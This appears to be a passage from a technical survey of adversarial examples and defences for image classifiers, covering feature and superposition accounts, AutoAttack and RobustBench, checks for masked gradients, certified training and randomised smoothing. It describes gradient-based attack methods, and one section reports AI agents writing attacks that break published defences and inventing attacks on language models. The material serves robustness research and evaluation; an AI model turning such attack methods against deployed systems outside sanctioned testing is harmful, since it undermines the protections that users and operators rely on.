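The targets were either random or set by a fixed rule, which might label every cat a "deer". The table gives accuracy on the ordinary test images. Restricted ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

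| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is the harder test because it labels every altered cat image "deer" in training. A network that relied on visible shapes would then get almost every test image wrong. The trained network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the tiny changes that also distinguishes real deer from other animals.

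Ilyas and colleagues also removed non-robust features from a training set by rebuilding each image to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network responds to. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with considerable robustness. The training data therefore partly determine how fragile a network is, even when the training method stays the same.

### Some adversarial examples are bugs

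The online journal *Distill* published a set of replies in August 2019, and in one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found a flaw in the experiment with random targets. An attack towards "deer" can add a faint trace of a robust deer feature, and with random labels nothing in the training set counteracts it. After training on that set, a linear classifier limited to provably robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. (Goh compares this with a total of 88%, which is the Restricted ImageNet figure; the CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%.) With fixed targets the same classifier scored 6.81%, below chance, so the result of the fixed-target experiment stands.

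*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels without any attack. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and kept only the 18,768 training images it misclassified, labelled with its wrong predictions. A new network trained on these unaltered images reached 49.7%. Wallace concludes that the labels pass on what the first network had learned, as in distillation. In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agree that features pass from one network to the next, and suggest that Wallace's first network labelled a horse "frog" because the background was green. With fixed targets, visible clues of that kind point to the wrong answer, so they can't explain that result.

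The most damaging reply to a strong reading of the paper's title came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. Nakkiran changed the attack so that it had to fool one network while ten others, trained separately on the same task, continued to give the correct label. The attack minimised

J(target label, attacked network) + average of J(correct label, other networks)

This removes any pattern that the other networks would also classify as the target. The table compares it with ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10, using a rule that shifts each label to the next class.

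| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Transfers to a new network | Accuracy after training on the altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

Nakkiran's examples fooled their target almost every time, but a new network trained on them learned nothing useful about ordinary images. It learned from the visible shapes instead and gave the shifted label to over 70% of test images.

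Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns, in which the network has to tell nearly black squares from nearly white ones. A linear classifier can withstand L∞ changes of up to 0.9 on this task. When 10% of the training labels were wrong, a network was still robust after one pass through the data. But once it had trained long enough to memorise the wrong labels, it became so irregular that a change of 0.01 fooled it on almost every test image.

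Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results and said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argued that fixing bugs would not remove the examples that do. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction between features and bugs, and uses "adversarial bugs" to mean blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) proves that untrained networks with random weights also have adversarial examples, so learned features aren't necessary for them.

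Researchers also disagree about what non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them respond to small parts of things people see, such as a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are as useful as natural image features. If they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

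### Too many features for the space

Networks often represent more features than a layer has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles to each other, so activating one feature slightly changes the readings of others. On natural images this interference stays small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. Suppose a "cat" feature overlaps by 0.05 with each of 100 other features, and the attacker can change every feature by 0.1. Changing the cat feature shifts its reading by 0.1, and changing the others adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5. Small effects add up across features here, as they do across pixels in the linearity argument.

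In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this on an artificial task. Each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence, so they could recompute the correct label after every attack. When a small linear network had as many hidden dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded, because any change that altered the network's label also altered the correct one. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and the changes PGD found closely matched the direction calculated from the overlaps (cosine similarity 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match).

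The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the logits and used the overlaps between classes to predict how an attack would shift the logits of the classes not involved in it. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 with two dimensions but only 0.16 with ten. The two-dimensional network was also a poor classifier, with 58.7% accuracy compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one. Even a high correlation is partly due to arithmetic, because each logit is a weighted sum of the narrow layer's values. The correlation also describes the side effects of successful attacks, not how small a change they needed. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary.

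Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the primary cause. In toy networks that represent 100 features in 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them, more superposition generally made attacks more damaging, and adversarial training reduced superposition. But vulnerability dropped when features settled into opposite pairs, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest.

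Gorton and Lewis couldn't measure superposition directly in ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which express a layer's values as a combination of a few features from a large set. The autoencoders reconstructed the layers of adversarially trained networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, but simpler layer values might be easier to reconstruct for other reasons. They also couldn't change superposition in ResNet18 to see whether its robustness changed.

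### Transfer and readable images

The geometric theorems limit how far away errors can be, but they don't determine where the errors are. Two networks with the same error rate could make entirely different mistakes, so geometry alone doesn't predict that an adversarial example for one network will fool the other.

The feature account explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, because networks trained on similar data should learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on their fixed-target images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples. Nakkiran's examples fit the same pattern, since they did not transfer to other networks and training on them did not teach a network to classify ordinary images.

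Under the superposition account, an attack should transfer when two networks arrange their features in the same way. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, the transfer rate was 5% when the inputs were independent, 33% when they were active in pairs, and 98% when a stronger pattern of correlations forced every network into nearly the same arrangement.

The accounts also differ in what they predict about the images that adversarially trained networks produce. Ilyas and colleagues started from an unrelated picture and changed its pixels until a network's last hidden layer responded as it did to a chosen image. The result resembled the chosen image when the network was adversarially trained, but still looked more like the starting picture when it was an ordinary network. The feature account predicts this, because invisible changes can't produce the required response in a network that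 uses only robust features. Gorton and Lewis instead expect adversarially trained networks to be easier to interpret because less superposition lets single units stand for single concepts. The geometric theorems make no prediction about these images.

These explanations can all be partly true, but the feature and superposition accounts conflict over whether a feature's robustness depends on the network. Ilyas and colleagues define robustness as a property of a feature in the data. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how much it overlaps with the network's other features.

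Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to join the two accounts. In a toy network like Gorton and Lewis's, Elimadi made 30 features strong and 70 weak to represent robust and non-robust features. At all four sparsity levels tested, adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features, which left fewer features to pack into the same space. The set-up made this outcome likely, since the attack's budget was at least about five times the largest value a weak feature could take. The network also reconstructed its inputs instead of classifying them, and Elimadi leaves testing on real networks to future work.

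## 2019–2026: standard attack suites and attacks written by AI agents

Teams that published defences tested their own work. Their robust accuracies were hard to compare because their attacks differed in step size, number of steps and number of restarts. By 2019, most teams knew they should also try adaptive attacks, but outsiders still broke many of their defences.

### Thirteen defences that had tried adaptive attacks

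*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. The defences' inventors had tried adaptive attacks themselves, but these were too weak or aimed at the wrong part of the defence.

No single method broke all thirteen defences. One defence kept only the largest few values in each layer and set the rest to zero. The outputs jumped whenever the set of largest values changed, so the exact gradient at a point was nearly useless. Tramèr and colleagues instead made many small random changes to the image, measured how each changed the loss, and averaged the results to find a usable direction. Another defence added noise to each image and rejected the image if the differences between its logits shifted in an unusual way. They got past it by altering an image until its logits matched those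 of a genuine image from another class.

Their main advice was to attack the whole defence with a simple loss that rises only when the attack gets closer to success. An expert has to spend time doing this for each defence. Carlini and colleagues say in a later paper that researchers get little credit for breaking a single defence, so published attack papers tend to cover eight to thirteen at once. That leaves many defences that no outsider has attacked.

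### AutoAttack

Also in 2020, Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set the step size automatically. A poorly chosen step size makes a network look more robust than it is, because the image jumps back and forth across the best point if the steps are too long and never reaches it if they are too short.

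Automatic projected gradient descent (APGD) starts with steps of twice the budget ε and checks its progress at fixed points. In a run of 100 steps, the first checks come after steps 22, 41 and 57, and later ones are closer together. At each check, APGD halves the step size if either of these is true:

- Fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The step size didn't change at the last check, and the highest loss found so far hasn't risen since then.

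After halving the step size, APGD goes back to the image with the highest loss so far. The large early steps explore the whole region within the budget, and the smaller later ones refine the best result. The user only has to choose the total number of steps.

The first attack in the set uses APGD with the cross-entropy loss, which defensive distillation had shown to be unreliable when logits are large. The second uses a new loss, the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR). For an image with correct label y, it is

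DLR = −(Z_y − max over i ≠ y of Z_i) / (Z_π1 − Z_π3)

where π1 is the label with the largest logit and π3 the label with the third largest. The numerator is the correct label's logit margin, as in the Carlini–Wagner attack. While the network is right, the loss lies between −1 and 0, and it becomes positive once a wrong label wins.

Dividing by the gap between the first and third logits cancels their scale. The table compares two sets of logits, the second ten times as large as the first. Each set lists the correct label's logit first.

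| Logits | Slope of cross-entropy with respect to the correct logit | DLR |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 5, 1) | −0.048 | −3/7 |
| (80, 50, 10) | −9 × 10^−14 | −3/7 |

Multiplying the logits by ten makes the gradient of the cross-entropy so small that a computer may round it to 0. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) and its gradient with respect to the pixels stay the same, so scaling up the logits alone can't weaken an attack that uses DLR. The plain logit difference and its gradient grow with the logits, so extreme rescaling could in principle cause numerical problems.

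The DLR loss can rise without any progress towards a wrong label, which is one reason to run more than one attack. The two-pixel network shows this if it gains a third label, C, with a logit fixed at 0. At (0.6, 0.4), the logits are 1.0, 0.6 and 0, and DLR is −0.4. Its gradient with respect to the two pixels is (0.4, −1.6), and multiplying all the logits by 100 does not change it. An attacker following this gradient would darken x2, which reduces A's margin over B, but would also brighten x1, which leaves that margin unchanged and only widens the gap between A and C.

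The third attack, FAB (fast adaptive boundary), looks for the nearest adversarial example. Like DeepFool, it treats the decision boundary as flat near the current image. The fourth, Square, uses no gradients, so a defence that only masks its gradients should do badly against it. Square changes randomly placed squares of pixels and keeps each change that brings the network closer to an error.

AutoAttack runs the four attacks in order, giving each one only the images that the network still classifies correctly. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. In a *RobustBench* tutorial by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, the network correctly labels 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 images before any attack. Ordinary PGD leaves 29 correct, APGD with cross-entropy leaves 27, and running APGD with DLR on those 27 leaves 26.

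Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than originally reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. Even a sound defence can lose several points. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) reported 58% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, and AutoAttack gives 53.42%.

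### The best robust accuracies on RobustBench

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests every model with AutoAttack. A fixed set of attacks can't adapt to an unusual defence, so Croce and colleagues restrict which models they accept. A model must in general have non-zero gradients, and it must not make random choices or run an optimisation loop when it classifies an image. These rules exclude the main ways of masking gradients that had misled earlier evaluations. The organisers also invite adaptive attacks on the listed models, so that the leaderboard shows the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each one.

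The table gives the best listed model for each dataset and budget.

| Dataset | Budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% |

For comparison, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network on the list has a clean accuracy of 94.78%, and the ordinary ImageNet network has 76.52%. Both have 0.00% accuracy under attack.

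On CIFAR-10, the best L∞ model is only about one point less accurate on clean images than the ordinary network. But an attacker can still change its answer on a fifth of all test images by altering each pixel value by at most eight brightness steps. The ImageNet leader is more accurate on clean images than the ordinary network listed, but its design is also much larger and newer. *VanillaBench* (2026) therefore looks up the accuracy that each robust model's design reaches with ordinary training.

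Much of the progress since 2018 has come from more training images. Four CIFAR-10 entries use the same network design, WideResNet-70-16, with different training data:

| Year | Training images | Robust accuracy, L∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | CIFAR-10 only | 57.14% |
| 2020 | CIFAR-10 and additional images | 65.87% |
| 2021 | CIFAR-10 and images from a generative model | 66.10% |
| 2023 | CIFAR-10 and images from a better generative model | 70.69% |

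The training methods also differ somewhat, so the data may not account for the whole gain. The current leader, from 2024, is an even larger network. *VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, counts 98 CIFAR-10 models on the L∞ leaderboard, and none is newer than 2024, so the leaderboard may not include the most robust networks of 2026.

Another way to recover clean accuracy is to combine an ordinary network with a robust one. One such mixture on the list has a clean accuracy of 95.19% and a robust accuracy of 69.71%, which is four points below the leader's.

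A high place on the list is weak evidence that a network will resist other kinds of change. Croce and colleagues tested several CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network labelled 74.4% correctly, while three networks trained to resist L∞ changes got between 22.0% and 38.8% right. Fog is an unusually bad case for these networks, and adversarial training helps on average across the 15 or so standard kinds of corruption.

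### Weak attacks and whole curves

AutoAttack measures a model's accuracy under attack at one perturbation budget, but it doesn't show how much lower that accuracy would be under a better attack. AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues' comparison of 102 attack implementations, addressed this by measuring each attack against the best result of all the attacks combined. It found that for the Carlini–Wagner attack, the choice of software library could matter more than the choice of algorithm, so a defence can look strong because it was tested with a poor implementation of a good attack.

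Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, explain how AttackBench calculates its score. For each image, it records the distance of the closest adversarial example that any attack found. These distances give a curve of robust accuracy against budget, which falls to zero at some budget ε_min where every image has been fooled. Each attack also has its own curve, which lies on or above the combined one. The score is

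(a · ε_min − area under the attack's curve) / (a · ε_min − area under the combined curve)

where a is the clean accuracy.

Suppose two images are classified correctly and their closest known adversarial examples are at distances 2 and 4. An attack that finds examples at 3 and 4 has an area of 3.5, compared with 3 for the combined curve. With ε_min = 4, its score is (4 − 3.5) / (4 − 3), or 50%. If the second image's closest known example were at 10 instead, and the attack found it, ε_min would be 10 and the same miss on the first image would give (10 − 6.5) / (10 − 6), or 87.5%. A few very robust images can raise every attack's score, so a score of 98% doesn't mean that the distances are within 2% of the best.

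Scionis and colleagues used this score to combine attacks that look for the smallest change, including the attack by Rony and colleagues that had removed the constant c. They started with no attacks and repeatedly gave more computation to whichever attack would raise the score most per additional pass through the network. They chose the combinations using 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others, with up to 12,000 passes per image.

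In L2, the new combination matched or beat AutoAttack at the standard budget on all 13 test networks and left robust accuracy 1.5 points lower on average. The largest difference was on an ImageNet network, where AutoAttack left 20.3% of images correct and the new combination left 15.5%. But the 13 test networks had all been trained to resist changes in other norms. The two methods differed by at most 0.1 points on the four networks trained only for L2, which were among the 17 used to choose the combinations. In L∞, AutoAttack was stronger at the standard budget by 0.2 points on average over the test networks. The L∞ figures on RobustBench, and the L2 figures for networks trained to resist L2 changes, are therefore probably close to what today's gradient attacks can achieve.

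The ranking of the defences also depends on the perturbation budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 defences moved by at least five places. When they varied the L∞ budget on ImageNet, all ten defences moved by at least two. They saw only one pair of defences change order above the standard L∞ budget, so most of the L∞ changes presumably happen at smaller budgets, where clean accuracy matters more.

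Changing the norm makes an even larger difference. The CIFAR-10 network that ranked first in L∞ had an accuracy of 66.5% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The new combination reduced its accuracy to 7.8% when the attacker could instead change the pixel values by a total of 12 in the L1 norm.

All the attacks in these combinations use gradients, so they can't fairly test a defence that masks gradients, as Scionis and colleagues acknowledge. AutoAttack's Square attack, which doesn't use gradients, is still useful for testing such defences.

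AutoAttack can be slow, especially on robust networks, because every surviving image goes through all four attacks. In the L∞ tests by Scionis and colleagues, the average number of passes per image ranged from 192 for a network with no robust accuracy to 6,691 for one with 67.8%. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues needed 5.4 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor to test a large ImageNet network on 1,000 images.

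Wang and colleagues propose a faster first check. They compute one gradient for each of a few images and measure how well the places where the gradient changes sharply match the edges in the image. Without using known robustness results, this measure ranked pairs of models in the same order as the attacks about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It can help decide which models to test first, but it doesn't estimate how many images an attacker could alter successfully.

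### Checking a new defence for masked gradients

A defence proposed in June 2026 shows how researchers can check for masking. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by trial and error. The classifier picks a label, sometimes at random, and gets a reward of 1 if the label is right and 0 otherwise. The table compares this method with ordinary training for a small CIFAR-10 network. The attacks in different rows may use different budgets, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

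| Test | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 90.74% | 88.50% |
| PGD on the network itself | 5.00% | 55.77% |
| PGD examples made on an ordinary network | 5.81% | 8.29% |
| APGD with cross-entropy | 15.42% | 16.71% |
| Square | 11.60% | 11.96% |

The attack budget is a reason to doubt the new training method, which looks like a major advance when judged by PGD alone. The budget was 7.0 in L2, fourteen times the one RobustBench uses. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a change of that size moves every value by about 32 of its 255 brightness steps. An attack allowed to make such large changes should fool the classifier on nearly every image, so PGD's failure on more than half of them suggests that it got stuck.

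The other rows confirm this. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary network cut accuracy to 8.29%, even though the attacker never used the defended network's gradients. This is one of the warning signs Athalye and colleagues listed. APGD, which shortens its steps when progress stops, and Square each removed nearly all of the defense's advantage over ordinary training.

Zou and colleagues ran these checks themselves and acknowledge that the training method doesn't remove the adversarial examples. They also show why PGD fails. On the ordinary network, successive gradients during the attack pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. On the new network, the similarity was about −0.2, so each step partly undid the one before.

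Measurements like these can explain why an attack failed, but they don't replace testing accuracy. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded complete PGD attacks on small classifiers of clothing images and found that adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracies had similar loss curves and similar agreement between successive gradients.

The paper's remaining claim is that reinforcement learning helps when combined with adversarial training. The combination scored 36.27% against APGD with cross-entropy, compared with 24.87% for adversarial training alone. Against Square, the scores were 32.41% and 19.55%. Since Square uses no gradients, gradient masking alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

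PGD still exaggerates the combined network's robustness. The network scored 48.63% when PGD attacked it directly but 22.56% on examples generated using another adversarially trained network. Zou and colleagues also trained for 2,000 passes through the data with reinforcement learning but only 100 with ordinary learning. If the adversarially trained versions differed in the same way, the longer training could account for some of the improvement.

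### Attacks written by AI agents

Checks of this kind follow a routine, but writing a new attack for an unfamiliar defence has taken expert work. AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and colleagues, measures whether AI agents can do it. An agent receives a defence's paper and code and has to write a program that produces adversarial images. The benchmark then runs the defence on those images and measures the percentage it still labels correctly, so no person has to judge the attack.

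Carlini and colleagues wanted the code to be as untidy as real research code. They started with 612,495 papers and used a simple text classifier, then a language model, to narrow them to 1,652 that might describe defences. They then picked out by hand the 211 that were clearly defences, differed from one another and had public code. Most of the programs no longer ran, usually because they needed outdated software or lacked instructions. They were left with 51 working implementations from 46 papers.

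Another 24 defences came from a Google course on testing robustness. These are also real defences, but rewritten for teaching to be as simple and easy to analyse as possible. Comparing the two groups shows how much of the difficulty comes from the code.

The conference version of July 2025 gives these shares of defences broken:

| Attacker | Real implementations | Teaching versions |
|---|---|---|
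| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 13% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 37% | 87% |

The two Claude models did almost equally well on the teaching versions, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defenses. A test using only clean, simplified code would have missed most of the difference between them.

Some of the defences already had published attacks, which the models could have seen in training. Carlini and colleagues doubted that this helped much. When they gave the agents the attack paper in tests for the March 2025 version, the success rate didn't improve significantly. They also warned that breaking one of these implementations doesn't prove that the underlying method is useless, because some were simplified or had poorly chosen settings.

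These results are for agents from mid-2025. The best agent in the March version had broken 21% of the real implementations, so the best result rose by 16 points in about four months. The models in the table are now several generations old, and current agents would probably break a much larger share. The newest model in the project's public logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, is Claude Sonnet 3.7.

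Agents can now also invent attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), they read existing attack programs and their results, proposed changes, tested them and repeated the process without human help. The resulting attacks outperformed more than 30 existing ones, although the targets were language models, not image classifiers.

If AI agents can also write adaptive attacks on image defences, a new defence could face dozens of them before publication. Croce and colleagues built RobustBench around a fixed set of attacks partly because experts took too long to write adaptive ones.

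## 2018–2026: guarantees for larger networks and what they leave out

The exact verifiers of 2017 could take hours on networks with a few hundred ReLUs. Later verifiers became faster by starting with a rough lower bound on the logit margin and refining it only when necessary. Researchers also learned to train networks for which a rough bound is good enough.

### Intervals, lines and cases

In the two-pixel network, A's margin is

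ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) − 0.4

and a certificate for label A has to prove that this stays positive for every allowed image. Take the image (0.6, 0.4) with an L∞ budget of 0.15, a case that Reluplex could settle exactly.

Interval bound propagation records only the lowest and highest values each quantity can take. Here x1 lies between 0.45 and 0.75 and x2 between 0.25 and 0.55, so x1 + x2 lies between 0.7 and 1.3, and x1 − x2 between −0.1 and 0.5. After the ReLUs, the ranges are 0.7 to 1.3 and 0 to 0.5. The lower bound on the margin is therefore 0.7 − 0.5 − 0.4 = −0.2, so it does not prove that the margin stays positive. The bound is this low because it combines the smallest sum, which needs x1 = 0.45, with the largest difference, which needs x1 = 0.75.

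Linear relaxation avoids most of this loss by keeping track of how each quantity depends on the pixels. The first ReLU is always active, so only the second one causes difficulty. Write b for x1 − x2. Between b = −0.1 and b = 0.5, the graph of the ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its end points, so

ReLU(b) ≤ (5/6) · (b + 0.1)

Substituting this line for the ReLU gives

margin ≥ (1/6) · x1 + (11/6) · x2 − 0.483

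Both pixels have positive coefficients, so the right-hand side is smallest when both are as dark as the budget allows. At (0.45, 0.25) it equals 0.05, which proves that the label stays A. The true minimum is 0.1.

In a deeper network, the verifier repeats this substitution backwards through the layers until the bound depends only on the pixels. When it needs a lower bound on an undecided ReLU, it can use any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1. As Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, tightens such bounds with gradient ascent, which attackers also use to find adversarial images.

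At a budget of 0.18, the linear bound falls to −0.04 and the proof fails. Branch and bound then splits the problem on the undecided ReLU. If x1 is at least x2, the margin is 2·x2 − 0.4, which is at least 0.04. Otherwise it is x1 + x2 − 0.4, which is at least 0.24 even without using the constraint that x1 is less than x2. Both bounds are positive, which certifies the label. In a larger network, the program computes a fast bound for each case and splits further only where that bound is negative, so one positive bound often settles a huge group of cases.

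| Method | Lower bound on A's margin | Budgets it can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.4 − 4ε | below 0.1 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.5 − 3ε, for ε of at least 0.1 | below 0.167 |
| Branch and bound | 0.4 − 2ε, which is exact | below 0.2 |

### Training networks to be provable

Better bounds alone are not enough to prove that adversarially trained networks are robust. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained five such networks on three image datasets. Under AutoAttack, the networks still classified between 33% and 99% of the images correctly, depending on the dataset and perturbation budget. The researchers then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on the first ten images in each setting for up to 1,000 seconds per image, and it certified none of them.

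Certified training changes the network instead. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, trace the usual loss to Wong and Kolter (2018). It is cross-entropy with each margin replaced by a proved lower bound. For the two-pixel network, the loss on the unaltered image is 0.51. At a budget of 0.15, a sign step finds the worst image, where the margin is 0.1 and the loss is 0.64. The interval bound of −0.2 on the margin gives a loss of 0.80. Adversarial training would reduce the 0.64, but an attack that misses the worst image underestimates the worst-case loss. Certified training reduces the 0.80, which is always an upper bound on that loss. With two labels, if this upper bound is below 0.69, the lower bound on the margin is positive and the image is certified.

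Also in 2018, Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks with a bound from semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) still uses a network trained this way, with one hidden layer of 500 units, as a test case.

Most current methods use intervals. Gowal and colleagues, who introduced interval training, had to increase the allowed perturbation gradually over hundreds of passes through the data to keep training stable. Intervals are the loosest of the common bounds, yet training on them gives better results than training on linear relaxations. Melis and colleagues cite two explanations from earlier work: tighter relaxations make the loss less continuous and so harder to minimise, and interval training produces networks on which intervals are accurate.

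The small network shows how the second effect could arise. Suppose training changed the logits to Z_A = ReLU(2·x2) and Z_B = 0.4. The margin would be the same as before wherever x1 is at least x2. But x1 would no longer enter the calculation twice with opposite effects, so intervals would give the exact minimum margin of 0.1.

Pushing networks into this form greatly reduces their accuracy on unaltered images. With pure interval training for an L∞ budget of 2/255, a CIFAR-10 network labelled 67.49% of unaltered images correctly, and a verifier certified 55.99%. Newer methods therefore combine intervals with attacks. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted sum of the PGD loss and the interval loss, while SABR computes intervals only for a small box around an adversarial example. These mixed losses are no longer upper bounds on the worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not guarantee robustness,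 and a verifier has to check each image after training.

Melis and colleagues replaced the PGD part with distillation from an adversarially trained teacher. The student learns to give attacked images the softmax values that the teacher gives the clean ones, while the interval loss keeps it provable. Here are the results for CIFAR-10:

| L∞ budget | Network | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Certified |
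|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | none of 10 tried |
| 2/255 | Student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | none of 10 tried |
| 8/255 | Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

For the students, the accuracy measured under attack is close to the proven minimum. The true robust accuracy at 8/255 must lie between 35.84% and 36.69%, so no future attack can lower the measured figure by more than 0.85 points. The teacher is probably more robust than the student, but by an unknown amount. The student's guarantee came with a loss of almost 20 points in ordinary accuracy.

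At this larger budget, the newer methods have gained little. Plain interval training already certified 35.28%. Kaulen and colleagues tuned every method with the same care and found that older methods held up well. They concluded that progress at larger budgets had stalled. They also noted that researchers commonly choose a network's training settings by its results on the test images. When they instead chose the settings using images held back from the training set, every method did worse on CIFAR-10. Published figures, including some of their own, are therefore somewhat higher than the networks would achieve on new images.

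### Networks that cannot enlarge a change

Each layer of AlexNet has a limit on how far it can stretch the difference between two images, and these limits multiply to about 790,000. If every layer has a limit of 1, so does the whole network. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds such a network from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Between these steps, the network shifts some values sideways and takes absolute values, and neither operation can enlarge a difference.

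If an image change of L2 length d moves the list of logits by at most d, the difference between two logits can shrink by at most √2·d. A margin of 1 between the top two logits therefore guarantees that the label stays the same up to a distance of about 0.71. Certifying an image this way needs no search, because the network already computes the margin when it classifies the image.

Earlier networks of this kind were small and stopped improving as they grew. Hu and colleagues reduced the computation needed for training enough to reach two billion weights, and accuracy was still rising with size. On ImageNet, the network is provably correct on 41.2% of images at an L2 budget of 36/255 and, with different training settings, on 22.4% at a budget of 1. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour picture, the smaller budget changes each value by less than a tenth of a brightness step, and the larger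 one by only two thirds of a step.

Limiting how fast a network's outputs can change also works best for larger L∞ changes on CIFAR-10. SortNet, which does this, has a certified accuracy of 40.39% at 8/255, about five points more than the best ReLU network in Melis and colleagues' comparison. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) is about training ReLU networks, but it leaves 8/255 out of one comparison because networks with such limits are so clearly ahead there.

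### Averaging over random noise

Unlike the methods above, randomised smoothing uses only the network's output labels, not its internals, so it works for a classifier of any size or design. Cohen and colleagues gave it a firm theoretical basis in 2019. As *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes it, the method builds a new classifier that returns the label the original would give most often when normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel value.

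Let p_A be the probability of the most common label under the noise, and p_B that of the runner-up. The smoothed label cannot change within an L2 distance of

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, as before. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two terms are 1.28 and −1.28, and the guaranteed distance is 0.64.

The reasoning starts from the cloud of noisy copies around the image. If an attacker moves the image by a distance d, the whole cloud moves by d, and most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. The leading label loses the most if the original classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. In that worst case, the label's share of the copies falls to

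Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ)

At d = 0.64, this is Φ(0), so the runner-up's share has risen from 10% to 50%. For any shorter move, the leading label stays ahead, however the original classifier behaves.

The theorem is exact, but nobody can compute p_A exactly for a real network. Instead, a program classifies a large sample of noisy copies and estimates a value that p_A almost certainly exceeds. If 1,000 copies all receive label A, p_A is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, which gives a distance of 1.23 for σ = 0.5. The guarantee is therefore statistical, and each certificate has a small, known chance of being wrong. Even 100,000 copies that all agree would raise the distance only to about 1.9. More noise gives larger distances, but the original classifier then has to recognise noisier pictures.

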